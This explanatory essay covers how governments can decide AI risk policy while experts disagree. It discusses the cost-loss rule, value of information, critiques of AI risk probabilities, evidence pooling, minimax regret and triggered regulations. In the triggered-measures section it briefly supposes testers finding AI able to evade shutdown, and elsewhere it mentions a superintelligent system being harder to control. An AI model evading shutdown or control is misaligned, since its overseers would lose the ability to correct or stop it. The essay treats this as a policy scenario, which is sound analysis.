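A panel can overreact to a single striking result. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, traders began to bet heavily that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signalled a stop, and they were right. The company chose an example that favours its own forecasters, but overreaction is a common mistake.

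AI results are easy to overread because they arrive in bursts. METR's record for 80% success doubled between 20 April and 8 May 2026 because METR published a result for one new model, which made months of development visible at once. This jump does not mean that AI abilities were doubling every 18 days.

A new model also tends to set several records at once. Suppose it passes three tests, and passing any one of them would triple the panel's odds of the hospital attack. If the panel treats the tests as independent, it multiplies the odds by 27, and its estimate rises from 6% to 63%. But if all three tests measure much the same ability, the estimate should rise only to about 16%.

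A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warned that if organisers test enough AI systems, one will eventually pass by chance. If each of 20 models has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A panel should ask for a second test on new tasks before it fully accepts a surprising result. It can still warn the government straight away, and in an emergency officials may have to act before the second test is finished.

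A panel that fears overreacting can explain away each surprise and stay behind the trend. To notice this, the secretariat can record every revision and the reason for it. If the panel uses its evidence well, its revisions should average about zero over time. Increases and decreases need not be equally common, because the estimate of a rare risk may fall slightly many times and then rise sharply once.

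If members repeatedly raise their estimates and never lower them, that would suggest they are adjusting too slowly. Superforecasters on LEAP raised their view of AI's impact by 0.39 levels in nine months. One increase could be a fair response to new evidence, but if they raise it by as much again next year, the organisers should ask them why they did not expect the second increase.

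## Deciding while experts still disagree

A government that waits for its experts to agree is choosing to take no precautions in the meantime. To choose more deliberately, it needs a way to base a decision on a disputed probability, or a way to decide without a single probability.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for precautions. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it prevents and p the probability of that loss if nobody takes the precaution. Acting costs C for certain, while not acting costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worthwhile if:

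p > C / L

In Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, for example, a precaution costs a tenth of the damage bad weather would do. The user should take it whenever the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10%.

Suppose a precaution against an AI catastrophe costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. For the panel split evenly between 0.12% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is 10.06% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The expected loss from doing nothing is therefore 10.06 units using the arithmetic mean, which justifies the precaution, but only 1.7 using the geometric mean of odds, which does not. The choice of formula would decide the policy for any such precaution costing between 1.7 and 10.06 units. An official who saw only one pooled number would not know that the panel's secretariat had decided the policy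 by choosing a formula.

If the precaution prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%, and even the mean would only just exceed it.

False alarms can also raise the threshold for issuing a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled users who ignore more warnings as false alarms become more common, and found that forecasters could then do better by waiting for a probability above C/L, the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. This matters more for a panel that issues regular alerts than for a law that companies must obey.

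After a season of forecasts, people who follow the rule can check whether it saved them money. A government cannot check the rule this way for a catastrophe that happens at most once, so it depends much more on starting with the right probability.

### What it is worth to learn who is right

Instead of pooling the two estimates, the government can work out what it would do if it knew which camp was right. Suppose each camp is equally likely to be right and the precaution removes the whole loss. The expected costs are:

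| | If the sceptics are right | If the worried camp is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 20 | 10.06 |
| Take the precaution now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn who is right, then choose | 0.12 | 5 | 2.56 |

Learning the answer before deciding lowers the expected loss from 5 to 2.56, so the information is worth up to 2.44, minus any harm from waiting for it.

Without such an answer, officials still do not have to decide which camp is right. With these figures, the precaution is better than doing nothing if the worried camp has more than about a 25% chance of being right.

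The value of 2.44 rests on four assumptions: the study is always correct, waiting does no harm, the precaution will be as cheap and effective later as it is now, and the government cares only about the average cost.

Delay can reverse the result. Suppose that, if the worried camp is right, a share w of its 20% risk comes before the government can learn this and act. Waiting then costs an extra 9.5w on average, which makes it worse than acting now once w exceeds about 26%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, a two-year study adds only about 0.26 to the average cost. If most of the risk lies in the next few years, waiting for the same study could easily be worse than acting now. Waiting is also worse if the precaution's cost would rise from 5 to more than 9.88, or if a late precaution would prevent less than about three-quarters of the loss.

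An imperfect study is worth far less than a perfect one. Suppose a study identifies the right camp 80% of the time. If the result supports the worried camp, the government takes the precaution, at a cost of 5. If it supports the sceptics, the remaining risk is 4.1%, just below the threshold, so the government does nothing. The average cost is 4.55, so the study is worth only 0.45. A study that is right less than 75% of the time is worth nothing, because the government should take the precaution whatever the result. A study accurate enough to be useful may not exist, since the best question from the adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the camps.

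Sometimes a government can take the precaution while it investigates. Suppose it pays for the precaution in five yearly instalments of 1 and can stop after a one-year study. This costs about 3.06 on average, which is better than waiting if more than about 5% of the risk falls in the study year. But this holds only if the government can actually stop. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that it can be difficult and costly to change course after choosing a form of regulation.

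### Whether risk probabilities belong in policy

All these calculations start from probabilities that may be poorly supported. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on them. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts and the physics involved. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction from AI has neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory, so forecasters can offer only their personal judgement.

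A good track record does not solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Showing that this forecaster is worse would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic score. Someone who greatly exaggerates very rare risks could therefore have an excellent record. The XPT results support their caution, since short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that if governments used such estimates at all, they should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, but the AI experts later proved more accurate on the tournament's AI questions.

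Their other argument is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models, for instance, would burden many people who do not accept the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects. They want policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

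Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to the essay's recommendations, though not to its criticism of the risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle and doesn't help estimate the risk.

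Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends numerical estimates because they show how opinion changes. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the combined Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February. This example only partly answers the criticism, because wars have more precedents than AI extinction does. Hickman argues more convincingly that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, only a vaguer one.

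Under the cost-loss rule, a government that declines to spend 5 to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if no official names a probability. Its officials could reasonably answer that the figure of 5 understates the burden because the precaution also restricts freedom, but they should then say so.

Some people argue that a rough estimate of the risk is enough to justify action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. If the loss would be 100, a 1% risk would justify spending up to 1 to prevent it, but not 5. If extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, any effective precaution is justified, however unlikely the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to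 Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their objection is convincing for infinite losses, but it does not rule out the calculation for large finite ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected cost-benefit analysis based on risk probabilities, adding that the effects of each policy are just as uncertain. They also classed catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, which further research might show to be zero, unlike the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that this distinction is invalid. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters had differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one.

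The AI Futures Project also recalled early 2020, when some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. That case shows the danger of treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety. It cannot show how often such fears come true, because it was picked in hindsight, and the project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910.

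By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that measures need special justification if they act on anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They regard voluntary testing before a model's release as fairly mild, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that broader restrictions can work for long, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

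Some of the forecasters have also changed their views. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the researchers behind the adversarial collaboration now think alternatives to single probabilities deserve more weight.

### Ranges, belief and plausibility

The simplest alternative is to use a range of probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, which give a range of possible values to reflect what an assessor does not know. For the two camps, the range is 0.12% to 20%. If the loss is 100, a fully effective precaution that costs less than 0.12 is worthwhile on both views, and one that costs more than 20 is worthwhile on neither. For a cost between those limits, such as 5, the range does not settle whether the precaution is worthwhile.

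In a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn separates randomness from ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you do not know.

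An expert's view of a catastrophe can be split in the same way into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to 100%. Lohn calculates the probability of the catastrophe from the first two values alone. An expert who assigns 25% to certainty that it will happen and 75% to certainty that it will not therefore gets a probability of 25%. So does an expert who assigns 0.1% and 0.3% to these and the remaining 99.6% to ignorance, although this second expert is saying that almost nothing is known.

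Lohn also shows how to combine two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose they are certain of safety for the remaining 85% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had instead meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

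With a 5% threshold, these results support different decisions. Dempster's 4.2% is too low to justify the precaution, Yager's range includes the threshold, and the range from 32% to 100% is far above it. The decision therefore depends heavily on what experts mean by the part of their answer that does not point to catastrophe. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the event happening.

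These two questions look more useful than the arithmetic. In the example, both experts give figures well above 5%, but Dempster's rule combines them into a figure below 5%. Extremising the geometric mean of their odds by a factor of 2 from a baseline of 50% gives the same result, and that baseline makes little sense for rare events. The rule also assumes that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same research, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which would give about 17%. Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results, that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, and that experts have had less practice estimating them.

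### Options that hold up under both views

Robust choice means looking for an option that gives acceptable results on every view the government takes seriously. A related method, minimax regret, considers how much worse each option's results would be than those of the best available option if a given camp of experts were right. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

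Suppose the government can also pay 1 for audits, incident reporting and stronger cyber defences, which would prevent 60% of the loss. The first two columns of figures are expected costs:

| Option | Sceptics right | Worried camp right | Regret if sceptics right | Regret if worried camp right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Audits and defences | 1.05 | 9 | 0.93 | 4 | 4 |
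| Full precaution | 5 | 5 | 4.88 | 0 | 4.88 |

A government using minimax regret would choose audits and defences. One that wanted the lowest cost in the worse case would choose the full precaution, which has a worse-case cost of 5, compared with 9 for audits and defences. If any expected cost up to 10 were acceptable, both options would be robust. With equal weight on the two camps, the average costs are 5.02 for audits and defences and 5 for the full precaution, which is too small a difference to settle the choice.

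Minimax regret does not account for how likely each camp is to be right. It would favor the audits even if the worried camp had only a 1% chance of being right, although doing nothing would then be much cheaper on average. It is also sensitive to extreme views. If the panel added one expert who put the risk at 90%, the largest regret for audits would rise to 32, and the method would favor the full precaution instead. Officials therefore need to decide which views to include before they see the result.

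In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions proved wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures.

Other policies would help if one camp is right and do harm if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect open AI models to spread defensive tools and limit the power of a few companies, but accept that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They expect limits on who may build powerful AI to have the opposite effects. They therefore doubt that compromise will work, and would cautiously promote openness while preparing to change course. The AI Futures Project sees less conflict, because rules for large companies and treaties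 between states could reduce both dangers. Where trade-offs remain, it would give much more weight to the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has faced. A government can use robust choice to decide which measures to start on, but not to settle this dispute.

### Measures agreed now and triggered later

Winter and Bullock want governments to gather information and build their ability to regulate now, while holding back most restrictions until the need is clear. They argue that this preparation must start early because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years.

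In the earlier example, preparation could make waiting the better choice. Suppose that, if the worried camp is right, 30% of the risk would come before an unprepared government could learn the answer and act. Waiting would then cost 5.41, compared with 5 for acting at once. If spending 0.5 on preparation cut that share to 10%, preparing and waiting would cost 4.01 in total.

Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. Their argument relies on the kind of reasoning about enormous stakes that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In the example, preparation is worth at most 1.49.

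Governments can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a named event happens. Sceptics and worried experts may both accept such a rule because they disagree about how likely the event is. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave only a 1% chance that, by the end of 2030, testers would find AI able to evade shutdown. If that finding triggered a precaution, they would expect the rule to cost, on average, only 1% of the precaution's full cost. The worried group thought the finding much likelier, but would lower its risk estimate only slightly if testers hadn't made it by then, so it would want other precautions as well.

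A badly chosen trigger can soon become useless. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions.

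A different problem is that vague wording makes it hard to tell when a model is getting close to a threshold. One of Microsoft's thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, for example, is "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skill. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* for numerical thresholds for this reason.

### What experts can settle and what officials must decide

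Experts can estimate how likely a harm is with and without a precaution, how much of the loss the precaution would prevent, what it would cost, and how much the risk would fall during a delay. A single "probability of doom" does not contain this information. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid. If everyone expects governments to divert it, the probability of disaster may be close to zero, but someone still has to pay for the diversion.

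Expertise in AI does not settle how to weigh deaths against economic growth, what people owe future generations, or how much freedom they should give up for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and describes this as a normative question. Economists can calculate an answer only after someone has made these value judgments.

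People can interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic.

Legislatures already make some choices about how much harm counts as catastrophic. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Experts can estimate how often AI might cause 50 deaths, but they cannot use a forecast to show that the threshold should be 50 rather than 500.

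Elected officials should choose whether to aim for the lowest average loss, the best worst case or the smallest regret, because the choice depends on how much a society will give up to protect itself against being wrong. Choosing a formula to pool the experts' judgments is more technical, because it depends on why they disagree. A panel can recommend a formula, but it should show officials whether a different one would reverse the decision.

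Ministers would then publish the cost and loss they have assumed and ask the panel a narrower question. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, they would ask whether the worried camp has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. If parliament judged the catastrophe to be twice as bad, a chance of about one in eight would be enough, even with the same evidence.
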